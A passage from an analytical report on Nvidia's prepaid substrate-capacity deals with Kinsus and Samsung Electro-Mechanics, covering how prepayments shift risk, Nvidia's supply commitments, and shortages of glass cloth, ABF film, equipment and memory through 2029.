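Both terms are defensible, because an amendment is an agreement and this one was new in November. But Samsung Electro-Mechanics has signed only one supply contract with Nvidia, in October, which the companies amended four weeks later. Readers who see only the summary could conclude that it signed a second contract in November.

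According to the summary, the agreements also support "additional substrate capacity and expanded production capabilities at existing factories". The text below it suggests that Kinsus is providing the additional capacity and Samsung Electro-Mechanics is improving existing factories. Nvidia therefore announced no new factory space in South Korea in November beyond what the companies had already agreed in October.

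Improving an existing factory can still add a useful amount of output. The company plans to run its lines more efficiently, tighten quality control and respond faster to changes in demand, 권 reports. For a hypothetical large substrate that needs ten build-up passes, raising the yield of each pass from 97 to 98 per cent would increase the share of good pieces from 74 to 82 per cent, giving 11 per cent more substrates from the same machines. Also raising the factory's utilization from 89 to 95 per cent would bring the total increase to about 18 per cent.

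An increase of that size would be small compared with the multiples Kinsus and Ibiden have promised, but it could arrive in 2027, well before the new Sejong lines open, and at far lower cost.

### The MLCC business

Samsung Electro-Mechanics has a much stronger position in MLCCs than in high-end substrates. Nam puts its share of the market for MLCCs in AI servers at an estimated 40 per cent, without saying who made the estimate. The article also cites the company's figure that an AI server needs more than ten times as many MLCCs as a conventional one. Both figures favour the company, and the article gives no method for either, but a large difference between the two kinds of server is plausible because AI processors draw much more current.

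I-Connect007 forecast that 3.7 million of the 14 million servers in 2026 would be AI servers. If each AI server uses ten times as many MLCCs as any other server, AI servers would use nearly four-fifths of all the MLCCs in that year's servers.

AI servers also need MLCCs that are harder to make. Yang Seung-soo, an analyst at Meritz Securities, estimates that an MLCC for AI takes three to five times as much production equipment as an ordinary one, because it has more layers to stack. Yang therefore expects a shortage even though demand for consumer devices remains weak, 박 (2026) reports in *이틀 만에 17% 급락에도...증권가는 "목표가 210만원*. Combined with the company's own figure, Yang's estimate suggests that the MLCCs in one AI server could require 30 to 50 times as much equipment as those in an ordinary server. This is an upper estimate, because some of the MLCCs in an AI server are presumably ordinary ones.

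The Korea Daily's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics MLCC* (2026) reports a record 775-million-dollar order for AI-server MLCCs in September and puts the company's total AI orders at over 2.2 billion dollars. *삼성전기, AI 서버용 MLCC '잭팟'···1조원대 수주* (이, 2026) gives a cumulative total of 1.82 trillion won (about 1.3 billion dollars) for AI-server MLCC orders. The Korea Daily's larger total may include other AI products.

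이 reports that platform companies have begun to sign long-term MLCC contracts directly with the company, and Nam adds that some customers have started making financial commitments to help it expand. MLCC buyers are therefore beginning to pay early to secure supply, as substrate buyers do.

Given its estimated market share, Samsung Electro-Mechanics almost certainly has MLCCs in servers with Nvidia processors already. Server makers now buy these capacitors themselves, and the November collaboration may replace those purchases with a direct supply agreement with Nvidia. It could also involve MLCCs embedded in the substrate, which the company would be well placed to develop because it makes both capacitors and substrates. Neither company has said which of these the collaboration covers.

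### Analysts and the share price

Korean analysts were optimistic about the company well before Nvidia named it as a supplier. In June, KB Securities raised its price target from 2.2 million to 3 million won. KB expected MLCCs and substrates to stay scarce for at least two years because few companies can make the kinds that AI servers need (이, 2026, *삼성전기, 목표가 300만원까지 올랐다···MLCC 초호황 진입*). It also thought Samsung Electro-Mechanics could win orders and raise prices if China's export controls on rare earths disrupted Japanese MLCC makers.

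Hana Securities raised its price target for Samsung Electro-Mechanics from 1.7 million to 3 million won in July, citing a worsening shortage of both MLCCs and FC-BGA substrates, as reported in 이데일리's *'170만→300만원' 삼성전기, 4500억 MLCC 장기계약…"공급부족* (2026). After the October agreement, iM Securities saw Nvidia's willingness to help pay for the lines as a sign that Nvidia could foresee its demand through 2028 and took the risk of a shortage seriously, according to 권.

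On the morning of 18 November, Samsung Electro-Mechanics shares rose 5.84 per cent to 798,000 won within half an hour of the market's opening, according to 성 (2026), in *[특징주] '엔비디아 협력 강화' 삼성전기 5% '급등'*. A few hours earlier, Nvidia had published strong forecasts and better results than analysts expected, which would have lifted its suppliers' shares even without the amendment. Investors also had few details of the amendment to judge, since Samsung Electro-Mechanics had given no amounts and had not yet made a regulatory filing about it.

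The summer's price targets don't show how much the shares could still rise. Targets of 2 million to 3 million won are two and a half to nearly four times the price that morning, and ordinary optimism doesn't explain so wide a gap. Either the shares had fallen a long way since the summer or the company had split them, and in both cases the targets would need recalculating before anyone could compare them with the November price.

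## How prepaid capacity works and who carries the risk

Nvidia is helping Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics pay for production lines that will deliver little before 2028. By paying early, it takes on some of the risk that a factory's owner and banks normally carry, and in return it gets a claim on scarce output. Neither supplier has published the contract terms, which determine how much of the risk moves to Nvidia.

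### From forecast to credited invoice

The customer first gives the supplier a forecast of how many substrates of each design it will need, often several years ahead. The supplier then works out how many presses, lasers and plating baths it would need to make them. Nvidia's forecasts depend on those of its own customers, which were the basis for the doubling that Kress spoke of in August, as Fortune (2026) reported. So if a cloud company overestimates its needs, the error reaches Kinsus and then its suppliers of machines and glass cloth.

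A forecast is usually not binding, so a supplier asked to build a factory also wants money up front. The customer may make a capacity prepayment, either all at once or in instalments as the building goes up and the machines arrive. Or it may buy the machines itself and place them in the supplier's plant.

The supplier then builds the new line. In the last shortage, key machines alone took 12 to 18 months to arrive. To qualify the finished line, the supplier makes trial substrates and the customer tests whether they stay flat, conduct properly and survive repeated heating and cooling. Chip companies generally approve one product on one line, so approval at an older plant usually does not carry over to the new one. The customer's risk is greatest just before the first delivery, when it has paid the whole sum and received nothing.

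The customer recovers its prepayment through credits on later invoices. In a hypothetical case, it prepays 1 billion dollars, and the supplier deducts 20 per cent from each invoice until that sum is used up. On an invoice for 100 million dollars, the customer pays 80 million in cash and the prepayment covers the rest. It recovers the full prepayment after buying substrates worth 5 billion dollars.

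| Purchases so far | Cash paid on invoices | Prepayment recovered | Prepayment outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | $1,000 million |
| $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| $3 billion | $2,400 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| $5 billion | $4,000 million | $1,000 million | none |

If the customer stops buying at 3 billion dollars, 400 million dollars of the prepayment is still outstanding. Depending on the contract, the supplier may keep that money, refund it, or let the customer spend it later or on other products. A refund could hurt the supplier badly, because the supplier would have to find the money just as it lost a large customer. The contract may also require a refund only if the supplier fails to deliver, and not if the customer stops buying.

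The credit rate affects how firmly the prepayment ties the customer to the supplier. At 50 per cent, the customer would recover its billion-dollar prepayment after 2 billion dollars of purchases and could then leave without losing any of it. A supplier worried about a slump should therefore want a low rate, which keeps the customer's money at stake for longer.

The customer also gives up interest. Suppose deliveries start two years after the payment and run at 1 billion dollars a year for five years. If the customer could earn 5 per cent on its money, the credits are worth only about 805 million dollars when it pays, 195 million less than the prepayment. That loss is equivalent to a price increase of nearly 5 per cent. For a supplier that would otherwise borrow at 8 per cent, the same prepayment saves about 290 million. The deal can therefore benefit both sides, even without counting the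 value of a secure supply, because a rich customer can finance the factory more cheaply than its owner can.

### Prepayments, purchase promises and shared investment

News reports use "investment" for several arrangements that spread the risk differently.

The buyer records a prepayment for substrates as an asset, moves the cost into inventory when the substrates arrive, and counts it as an expense when it sells the finished processors. The supplier records the cash and a liability, because it owes the customer substrates, and turns the liability into revenue as it delivers them. If several years pass between payment and delivery, accounting rules generally require the supplier to treat part of the arrangement as a loan and record interest on it.

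Under a minimum-purchase promise, the buyer agrees to take a set quantity or pay for any shortfall. The buyer pays nothing upfront, so neither company's balance sheet changes at the start. The buyer discloses the promise as a commitment in the notes to its accounts. If it later becomes clear that the buyer cannot use the goods, it must record the expected loss then, before the goods arrive.

Joint investment can mean that the customer buys shares in the supplier, sets up a company with it, or owns some of the machines in its plant. The customer then holds shares or equipment instead of credit against future invoices, so it has no automatic way to get its money back. It depends on the supplier's profits or the machines' resale value.

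An ordinary long-term contract sets prices and expected volumes, but often only the purchase orders for the next few months are binding, so the supplier has little committed revenue to show a bank when it seeks a loan.

| Arrangement | Buyer's accounts | Supplier's accounts | Main loss if the buyer stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | asset, later inventory | cash and a liability, later revenue | buyer loses unused credit unless refunded; supplier loses sales |
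| Minimum purchase | commitment in the notes | revenue on delivery | buyer pays for the shortfall |
| Joint investment | shares or equipment | new share capital, or machines it does not own | both, according to what each paid for |
| Ordinary long-term contract | firm orders only | revenue on delivery | supplier |

Real agreements mix these forms. A prepayment often comes with a purchase promise, and the "joint" funding of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' lines could legally be a prepayment. AT&S in Austria also seems to have a mixed arrangement, because it expects its customers' payments to raise revenue and earnings this financial year, long before the expansion is finished. A pure advance on future substrates would appear only as cash and a liability until delivery, so customers are probably paying partly for something AT&S provides now, for instance through higher prices on current deliveries.

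### Nvidia's commitments

Nvidia reports its commitments to suppliers as a single total, which grew almost eightfold in a year while its quarterly revenue doubled. The total was 50.3 billion dollars in October 2025, according to a copy of the finance chief's commentary published by Boardroom Alpha. A year later it was 390 billion dollars, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling).

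| Quarter ending | Revenue, $ billions | Supply commitments, $ billions | Commitments divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 95.2 | 1.4 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 119 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 279 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 390 | 3.4 |

The earlier and later totals may not cover exactly the same things. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists the January figure as "supply-related commitments", while the *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* has a line for "supply and capacity". The change of label can hardly explain most of the increase, though, because the biggest jump, $160 billion in one quarter, was mainly for memory.

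Comparing the commitments with revenue also makes them look smaller, because about three-quarters of revenue is gross profit. Nvidia records its payments to suppliers mostly as cost of revenue, which was about 29 billion dollars in the October 2026 quarter. At that rate, the 390 billion dollars of commitments would cover more than three years of costs. The commitments of a year earlier covered about ten months.

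Substrates can account for very little of Nvidia's commitments, because the world's output of ABF substrates in 2025 was worth 2 per cent of them. A change in what Nvidia has promised Kinsus or Samsung Electro-Mechanics would barely affect the total.

Nvidia's prepayments are much smaller than its supply commitments. In October 2025, it had 3.5 billion dollars of prepaid supply and capacity on its balance sheet, equal to 7 per cent of those commitments. Nvidia's commentary for the July 2026 quarter breaks down the commitments by year but gives no total for prepayments. That total has probably grown a lot or soon will, because the prepayment to KYEC, the reported sum for Kinsus and even 2 billion dollars for Ibiden would together exceed the October 2025 balance.

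Nvidia has also made commitments to its customers and to the companies that house their computers. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at 540 billion dollars, of which 150 billion is for things other than supply. The equivalent figure in July was 143 billion, for items such as cloud services, data-centre leases and share purchases, so supply accounts for nearly all the growth in total commitments since then.

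### Suppliers could be left with idle factories

A substrate maker that triples its capacity for one customer is in trouble if that customer's sales fall. The slump of 2023 and 2024 suggests that a prepayment would cover only a small part of the lost profit. When Nan Ya PCB's revenue fell in 2024, each dollar of lost sales reduced its operating profit by about 75 cents. In the invented example, the customer stops at 3 billion dollars of purchases, 2 billion less than expected. At Nan Ya PCB's rate, the supplier would lose 1.5 billion dollars of profit and could keep at most 400 million of the prepayment. Falling prices probably made Nan Ya PCB's losses worse, but even if the supplier lost only 50 cents of profit per dollar of lost sales, the prepayment would cover less than half of the loss.

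The timing of Nvidia's commitments adds to the danger. Of the $279 billion it had promised as of July, $267 billion was due by January 2029 and only $12 billion later. Kinsus's added capacity is due only a few months before January 2029, and Ibiden's new lines and the Sejong plant will probably reach full output after that date. Nvidia published that schedule before its October and November agreements, which may have added purchases in later years. Unless they added a lot, the new factories will reach full output when Nvidia has few firm purchase commitments left.

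One way suppliers can protect themselves is to also take orders from AMD, Intel and Broadcom, as Wang reports they are doing. Machines that make large ABF substrates for one company can make them for another once the line has qualified for the new product. If Nvidia lost sales to AMD, for example, a supplier to both could switch lines from Nvidia's substrates to AMD's.

That protection is weaker against a general fall in AI spending, because AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia sell to many of the same cloud companies and AI laboratories, and their orders would probably fall together. Intel's server CPUs would diversify a supplier's business somewhat more, although AI now drives part of that demand too.

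A prepayment is also less risky for the supplier than a bank loan. The supplier must repay a loan in cash, with interest, even when its factory is idle, but it repays a prepayment in substrates, and only as the customer buys them. Unless the contract requires a refund, the repayments stop when the orders stop. The more of the factory customers have prepaid for, the less likely a slump is to bankrupt the supplier, though the supplier would still lose most of the profit it had expected.

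In practice, bargaining power may matter as much as the contract. AT&S and a major customer reopened their terms in the 2023 slump. A supplier can rarely risk suing the company that buys a large part of its output. Nvidia would also have reason to compromise, because it would need the same factories in the next upturn. But it could withstand a dispute far more easily than Kinsus, since an unrecovered $400 million is about eight hours of Nvidia's revenue and nearly three months of Kinsus's.

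Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics therefore still carry much of the risk if AI demand falls. A firm minimum-purchase promise lasting well into the 2030s would protect them better than a larger prepayment with a high credit rate.

### Nvidia could be bound to buy too much

Nvidia has already lost money on supply it could not use. In the quarter ending April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a processor designed for China, after the US government began requiring export licences for it. The charge equalled a tenth of the quarter's revenue and covered both goods Nvidia held and goods it had promised to buy. According to Game Industry Library, a site that summarizes company filings, Nvidia's inventory provisions reached $3.6 billion in the first nine months of that financial year, up from $876 million in the same period a year earlier.

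Nvidia's commitments are now far larger. Wallstreetcn notes that investors could read them as confidence in orders or as a hedge against shortage, and advises investors to watch the prepayment and cancellation terms. If Nvidia can cancel most of its commitments a few months ahead at little cost, its real exposure is much smaller than $390 billion.

In August, Nvidia expected limited supply, not a lack of customers, to hold back its growth at least through fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028, according to 郑 (2026) in *业绩超预期、首次提前一年给营收指引，英伟达盘后涨超4%*. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that in November the company forecast revenue of 130 billion dollars for the current quarter and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent.

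Nvidia's revenue could fall to about 316 billion dollars in fiscal 2028, a quarter below this year's expected level, before the supply it had committed to buy as of July exceeded its needs. The July schedule lists 87 billion dollars of commitments for fiscal 2028, and the calculation assumes the gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent that 郑 reports Nvidia expects that year. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, its revenue this financial year will be about 424 billion dollars. Growth of 75 per cent would bring revenue to about 740 billion dollars in fiscal 2028, which implies costs of about 200 billion at the same margin, more than twice the July commitments.

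The true margin for error is smaller, because total commitments have risen by 40 per cent since July and not all of Nvidia's costs are purchases from suppliers. The commitments are also spread unevenly across components, so Nvidia could be stuck with unwanted memory while it is still short of the substrates it needs to build processors.

Prices are also a risk. According to 郑, memory prices have risen more than Nvidia expected, and Nvidia thinks they will rise further next year. Some of the growth in commitments may therefore reflect higher prices for the same amount of memory. If Nvidia has fixed those prices and the market falls, it will pay more than a competitor that waited.

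Nvidia's greatest danger is that several of its bets could fail together. In addition to its supply commitments, it has guaranteed up to 108.5 billion dollars of its customers' data-centre payments, almost all of it for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. The guarantees take effect in stages and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia has also invested nearly 50 billion dollars in leading AI laboratories, 郑 reports. Its holdings of listed shares rose from 12.9 billion dollars in January to 42.8 billion in July, according to OpenCapital's copy of its accounts. If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia could have to pay for components it no longer needed, cover customers' rent and write down its investments in the same year.

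GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* makes a similar criticism, that Nvidia's commitments secure capacity and customers but expose it more to financing problems and the failure of its partners. Before the latest commitments, in November 2025, Futurum Group analyst Daniel Newman asked "Is this demand real?" in a Fortune (2025) article about AI companies that invest in one another and buy one another's products. Kress said in August that Nvidia knew some people would call its support for an AI laboratory circular financing, but that it disagreed and considered its risk limited.

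The objection is much weaker for substrates than for memory, because a surplus of substrates costs much less than a shortage. If Nvidia spent 5 billion dollars a year on substrates (another invented figure), reserving 20 per cent too many would waste up to 1 billion. Having 5 per cent too few could cost it up to 37 billion in sales if revenue would otherwise be 740 billion. Nvidia should therefore reserve more substrates than it expects to need, so its prepayments don't show that it will use all the capacity it has reserved.

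### Rivals could be shut out

If Nvidia rationally reserves too much capacity, other chip companies may not get enough. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes the company as reserving capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage of its supply chain.

The harm to rivals depends mostly on whether the capacity is new. Suppose the world can make 100 units of high-end substrates, and Nvidia increases its use from 30 units to 75, or 2.5 times as much. If all 45 extra units come from new lines, everyone else still has 70. If half come from lines that suppliers take away from other customers, those customers are left with 47.5, about a third less than before. New lines also do some harm, because they need machines and glass cloth that a rival's factory could have used.

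Nvidia's largest rivals can compete with it for capacity. Wang reports that AMD now has its own investment partnerships, which prioritize substrates, packaging and testing. Orders and money from AMD and Nvidia have allowed Taiwanese suppliers to plan capacity into 2029 and 2030. AMD and, reportedly, Intel are also backing AT&S's expansion in Malaysia, and Ibiden is adding capacity for Intel.

Suppliers have their own reasons to keep AMD, Intel and Broadcom as customers. A supplier with only one large buyer is in a weak position to negotiate the next price, and it has no other large buyer if that one switches to a competitor. Suppliers therefore want to avoid depending on Nvidia, which gives the other three some protection, whatever Nvidia offers.

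Smaller chip companies are worse off once prepayment becomes normal, because they need spare cash two or three years before delivery to get substrates. A start-up with a good processor may not have it. Small buyers also get low priority in a shortage, as makers of car chips found in 2021. A supplier can help if its contracts allow it to sell reserved line time that Nvidia does not use, but only buyers that can wait for it would benefit.

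Competition law does not generally forbid a buyer to reserve a supplier's output. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill company was accused of buying up logs at high prices to drive out a rival. The US Supreme Court ruled that the rival had to show that the high bids led the company to sell its own products below cost, and that the company was dangerously likely to recover its losses later. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75 per cent, so such a complaint would probably fail. A complaint about exclusive contracts would have better prospects, and would depend mainly on how much of the market the contracts tie up and for how long. Nvidia has published multiples of capacity for its substrate agreements, but not the share of world supply they reserve.

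## What could still limit output between 2027 and 2029

Most of the capacity Nvidia has reserved does not exist yet, and some of it will open too late for the processors now on sale. In May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Vera Rubin would start shipping in the autumn, and volume shipments began in the quarter that ended in October. The roadmap Nvidia presented in March 2025 puts Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028.

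| Substrate lines for Nvidia | First production | Full output | Newest processor due at first production | Newest due at full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, existing lines | deliveries from 2026 | nearly full already | Rubin | Rubin |
| Unimicron, Guangfu | second quarter of 2027 | mid-2028 | Rubin | Rubin Ultra or Feynman |
| Kinsus, Youth campus | second half of 2027 | third quarter of 2028 (target for added capacity) | Rubin Ultra | Rubin Ultra or Feynman |
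| Ibiden, Ono | first quarter of 2028 | about first half of 2029 (estimate) | Rubin Ultra or Feynman | Feynman |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, new Sejong lines | September 2028 | 2029 | Rubin Ultra or Feynman | Feynman |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, new Busan lines | no date published | no date published | – | – |

The Ibiden estimate assumes that its ramp takes 12 to 15 months, as Unimicron has planned for its own.

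Substrates have to be ready some months before the computers they go into, because packaging, testing and rack assembly come afterwards. Existing lines will therefore make the substrates for Rubin's first year and most of those for the first Rubin Ultra systems. Unimicron's new lines may contribute a little to the Rubin Ultra launch. Kinsus's will probably start too late for the launch but in time for the following year's production. If Kinsus is expanding mainly for Vera, it will still have a product to make, because Rubin Ultra uses the same CPU. The new lines at Ono and Sejong will mostly serve Feynman and its successors.

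A production line that opens late can still make substrates for an older processor, because production of the previous generation continues after a new one launches. The greater risk is that a line equipped for today's substrates may be unable to make larger or finer ones for Feynman, since suppliers have to choose their machines before Nvidia's designs are final.

In June, Jensen Huang said the second half of 2027 would be "so much bigger than this year", the Taipei Times reported. By then, Unimicron will still be early in its ramp and Kinsus will only just have started, so most of the extra substrates will have to come from existing lines. 张 expects the limits on Nvidia's supply to ease substantially in 2027 and 2028. For substrates, the dates above point to 2028.

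### Glass cloth

The material in shortest supply is the woven glass in the substrate's core. Nittobo, a Japanese company, has over 90 per cent of the market for T-glass, the low-expansion cloth used in package substrates, according to 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*. In August, executives at Japan's large laminate makers told investors that a shortage of glass cloth was limiting their sales, much as they had said since about 2024.

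According to *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026), an article on an investment site, Nittobo melts glass, draws it into fibres, twists them into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. Laminate makers then coat the cloth with resin and press it together with copper foil, and substrate makers buy the finished sheets. Sean says yarn production is the slowest step to expand because it needs new furnaces. Without enough yarn, a new weaving plant cannot run all its looms.

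Nittobo has published dated steps for its total T-glass capacity, which it compares with its capacity in the financial year that ended in March 2026.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | first cloth from a new plant in Fukushima, Japan |
| March 2028 | capacity in Taiwan double its 2025 level |
| Year ending March 2029 | total T-glass capacity 3 times the base year |
| Year ending March 2030 | total T-glass capacity 3.6 times the base year |

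*Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the last step, which Nittobo added recently, will cost another 20 billion yen (about 127 million dollars). Before Nittobo added that step, its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said of the tripling of capacity that "even this expansion will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*.

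Tripling in three years means growing by 44 per cent a year, faster than the 36 per cent a year that Nvidia's substrate target implies. Nittobo's plan would be enough if Nvidia were the only buyer and its packages stayed the same size. But AMD and the cloud companies also want more T-glass, and TrendForce reports that AI smartphones have increased demand for thin cloth faster than expected. A substrate of the size Goldman Sachs expects in 2027 would use at least 2.8 times as much cloth as today's, and more if it needs a thicker core.

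The timing is a problem even if the final capacity is large enough. Unimicron's new lines are due to start before Fukushima ships its first cloth, so they will begin with cloth from Nittobo's existing plants, where all the output already has buyers. Kinsus is due to start at about the same time as the first Fukushima shipments, but a laminate maker still has to process that cloth first. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which will pay up to 2.4 billion yen of the Fukushima plant's 7.2 billion yen cost, expects the plant to raise capacity for the cloth used under the most advanced processors by about 200 per cent. The ministry's outline gives July 2027 as the start of supply but no date for reaching that capacity.

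*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) forecasts that the gap will last through 2027, which is consistent with Nittobo's dates. The shortage could well continue into 2028, since two of the four steps in the table come after 2027.

Nvidia is better placed than most buyers to secure Nittobo's glass cloth. Nittobo sells directly to laminate makers, and one of its executives told 小島 that the company used to have no reason to talk to Nvidia, but Nvidia has since approached it directly. TrendForce cites a Nikkei report that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's best cloth for 2026. Nittobo also said in August that it planned no further price increases for T-glass. When a supplier holds its price during a shortage, relationships and early bookings decide who gets the product, which favours a buyer as large as Nvidia.

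Other glass makers are trying to enter the market. Taiwan Glass is furthest along in the available reports. A broker cited in 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元* says customers in Taiwan and abroad have certified the company's T-glass. Its board has approved more than 9 billion Taiwan dollars to expand glass-cloth production in Taiwan and mainland China, according to 三立新聞網's *防彈玻璃？「這大廠」擴產利多 成交量破26萬張 股價逆勢漲逾6%*, though that sum also covers other kinds of cloth.

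DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) also names the Taiwanese companies Nan Ya and Fulltech, and warns that new cloth capacity adds to supply only after yields rise and customers approve the product. If Nittobo makes 90% of today's supply, its rivals would have to double their output to raise the total by 10%. That increase is small, but smaller amounts have been enough to cause both shortages and gluts of substrates.

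### ABF film

Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the film that insulates a substrate's copper layers. A substrate maker can't easily switch to another film, because it has tuned its lasers, presses and chemical baths to Ajinomoto's, and the customer has approved the result. It also can't stockpile the film for years, because the resin slowly hardens even in cold storage.

Demand for film grows faster than demand for glass cloth because a larger substrate usually has more layers as well as more area. Assuming a two-layer core, the AI substrate that Goldman Sachs expects in 2027 would have at least 18 build-up layers, compared with 12 or 14 today. The extra layers and larger area together would require about four times as much film as today's substrate.

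AI processors do not use all the film, so total demand would grow less than that. Suppose they use a quarter of it today. If every AI substrate needed four times as much, and nothing else changed, the world would need 75 per cent more film to make the same number of substrates.

In 2025 Nikkei reported that Ajinomoto planned to spend at least 25 billion yen by 2030 to raise its film capacity by about half. That increase would be too small in this example, but the plan predates the 2026 boom, and Ajinomoto has a strong incentive to enlarge it. Film plants mix and coat resin and need no glass furnaces, so Ajinomoto can probably expand faster than Nittobo. The 30 per cent price increase that Wccftech reported suggests film is in short supply. It is weaker evidence of a lasting shortage than the laminate makers' complaints about cloth, because Ajinomoto has a near-monopoly and can raise prices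 in any strong market.

### Machines

Unimicron's new chairman, Sam J. Hsieh, has said that shortages extend beyond substrates to the materials and equipment needed to make them. AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026) notes that many of the suppliers are small, specialized Japanese companies. These companies find it hard to double their output for a boom that may last only a few years, and, like the substrate makers, they remember the last slump. DIGITIMES also cited longer delivery times for equipment in its December forecast of a 40 per cent gap.

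In the last shortage, key machines took 12 to 18 months to arrive. If delivery times are similar now, machines ordered when Kinsus's board approved its first equipment budget in February 2026 would arrive by about August 2027, in time for production to start in the second half of that year. Machines ordered after the November agreement would arrive between November 2027 and May 2028. Kinsus could then just reach its target for the third quarter of 2028 if it installs and qualifies them within a few months. If deliveries now take 24 months, Kinsus will miss the target unless it ordered early.

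Larger substrates make the machine shortage worse because their extra build-up passes require more laser drills and plating baths for the same number of pieces.

### Why a finished factory can still lack material

A substrate needs core material, film and copper in fixed proportions, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. If Kinsus expanded its lines to 3.5 times their present capacity but could buy only 2.5 times as much core laminate, its output would rise to 2.5 times the present level and nearly 30 per cent of its line time would go unused. Nvidia's money for a factory does not by itself provide more cloth. According to Sean, Nittobo is funding a record 45 billion yen of capital spending this financial year from its own cash.

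New lines also waste more material. In 2021 DIGITIMES reported starting yields of 30 to 50 per cent. At a yield of 40 per cent, a new line would use nearly twice as much cloth and film for each good substrate as an experienced line at 75 per cent. As long as cloth is the scarcest input, a supplier with both kinds of line can make more substrates by filling the experienced line first. But the new line's yield improves only if it runs, so the supplier has to give up some output now to have more next year.

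Improvements at existing factories, such as those in Samsung Electro-Mechanics' November amendment, are more valuable than their small size suggests because a higher yield produces more substrates from the same cloth and machines.

Qualification can cause further delay if Nvidia has to approve a change of glass cloth or film as well as each new production line. A factory might then have spare T-glass from Taiwan Glass but be unable to use it for Nvidia because the approved design specifies Nittobo's.

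### Whether more substrates would mean more systems

Memory may limit Nvidia's output in 2027 as much as substrates do. Each AI processor needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are made of DRAM chips. In August, TrendForce predicted that DRAM supply would stay tight through 2027 and reported that Nvidia had responded by reducing the amount of HBM in Rubin Ultra. It is also uncertain when memory makers will finish validating HBM4e, the next version, according to the summary published by I-Connect007.

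Some of the measures Nvidia takes against the memory shortage will increase its need for substrates. If it cut the number of memory stacks in each processor by a quarter, the same supply of memory would equip a third more processors, each needing its own substrate. However, a processor with fewer stacks can use a smaller substrate.

The large additions to packaging capacity will arrive at about the same time as the new substrates or later. Amkor's Korean interposers are due by the end of 2028 and SPIL's new capacity by mid-2029. But TSMC, which does most of the packaging for Nvidia's AI processors, is also expanding. Wallstreetcn reported in September that UBS had raised its forecast for the industry's CoWoS capacity and expected it to grow strongly from this year's level. Packaging therefore looks less likely than memory to prevent extra substrates from raising output in 2027.

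Optical parts are also scarce. The chief executive of Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and other optical components, said in October that the company's optical devices were sold out until 2029, according to another Wallstreetcn report. Large AI systems need these parts to connect their racks, but a shortage would limit the size of the networks more than the number of processors.

Electricity supply limits how many processors customers can run. A Rubin processor draws up to 2,300 watts, so a million would draw up to 2.3 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce, not counting CPUs, memory outside the package, networking and cooling. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell modular data centres with Vera Rubin computers installed from early 2027. IT之家 (2026), in *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造*, reports that customers could have them running in as little as 14 days, but only once the site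 is ready. Preparing a site includes bringing in power, which often takes years. Nvidia can ship processors to customers who are still waiting for electricity, but they will not keep ordering more for long.

More substrates would probably let Nvidia build some additional systems in 2027, mainly where it has memory but lacks boards for a particular chip, such as Vera. A large increase in substrates alone would not produce an equally large increase in systems that year, but it might in 2028 if memory makers expand on time. By 2029, when Ono and Sejong should be at full output, power and customers' budgets are at least as likely as substrates to limit production.

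### Designs that would change the need for substrates

Packages were expected to grow sharply in 2027, but Rubin Ultra's reported switch from four dies to two and its reduced memory suggest slower growth. Goldman Sachs may have assumed the original design when it forecast a 120 by 150 millimetre substrate. There is still reason to build larger packages because they offer the fastest connections between dies, and Feynman could bring the increase once expected from Rubin Ultra.

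Nittobo is preparing a better glass cloth for larger packages. TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026) reports that the new cloth is due as early as 2028 and would lower thermal expansion by about 30 per cent, to 2.0 parts per million per degree. A core made with it would be stiffer and more stable, so it would bend less and raise the yield of large substrates. However, the new cloth would not add to the total supply, and it may well be harder to make at first than the present one.

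A glass-core substrate replaces the woven cloth and resin in the core with a solid sheet of glass. The glass is very flat and stiff, and its makers can match its thermal expansion to silicon's. It is also brittle, so manufacturers have to avoid cracking it when they make thousands of holes through it and fill them with copper, and avoid chipping the edges when they cut the panel.

Glass cores would reduce the need for T-glass but not for ABF film, because manufacturers would still build the wiring layers on both sides of the core with film, lasers and plating. Glass cores are unlikely to help much before 2029. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has made samples on a pilot line in Sejong, and it expected mass production after 2027 when it announced its preliminary agreement with Sumitomo Chemical in late 2025. Intel, which has worked on the technology for more than a decade, has said only that it will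 arrive in the second half of this decade. The lines Nvidia is funding at Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics are for ordinary ABF substrates.

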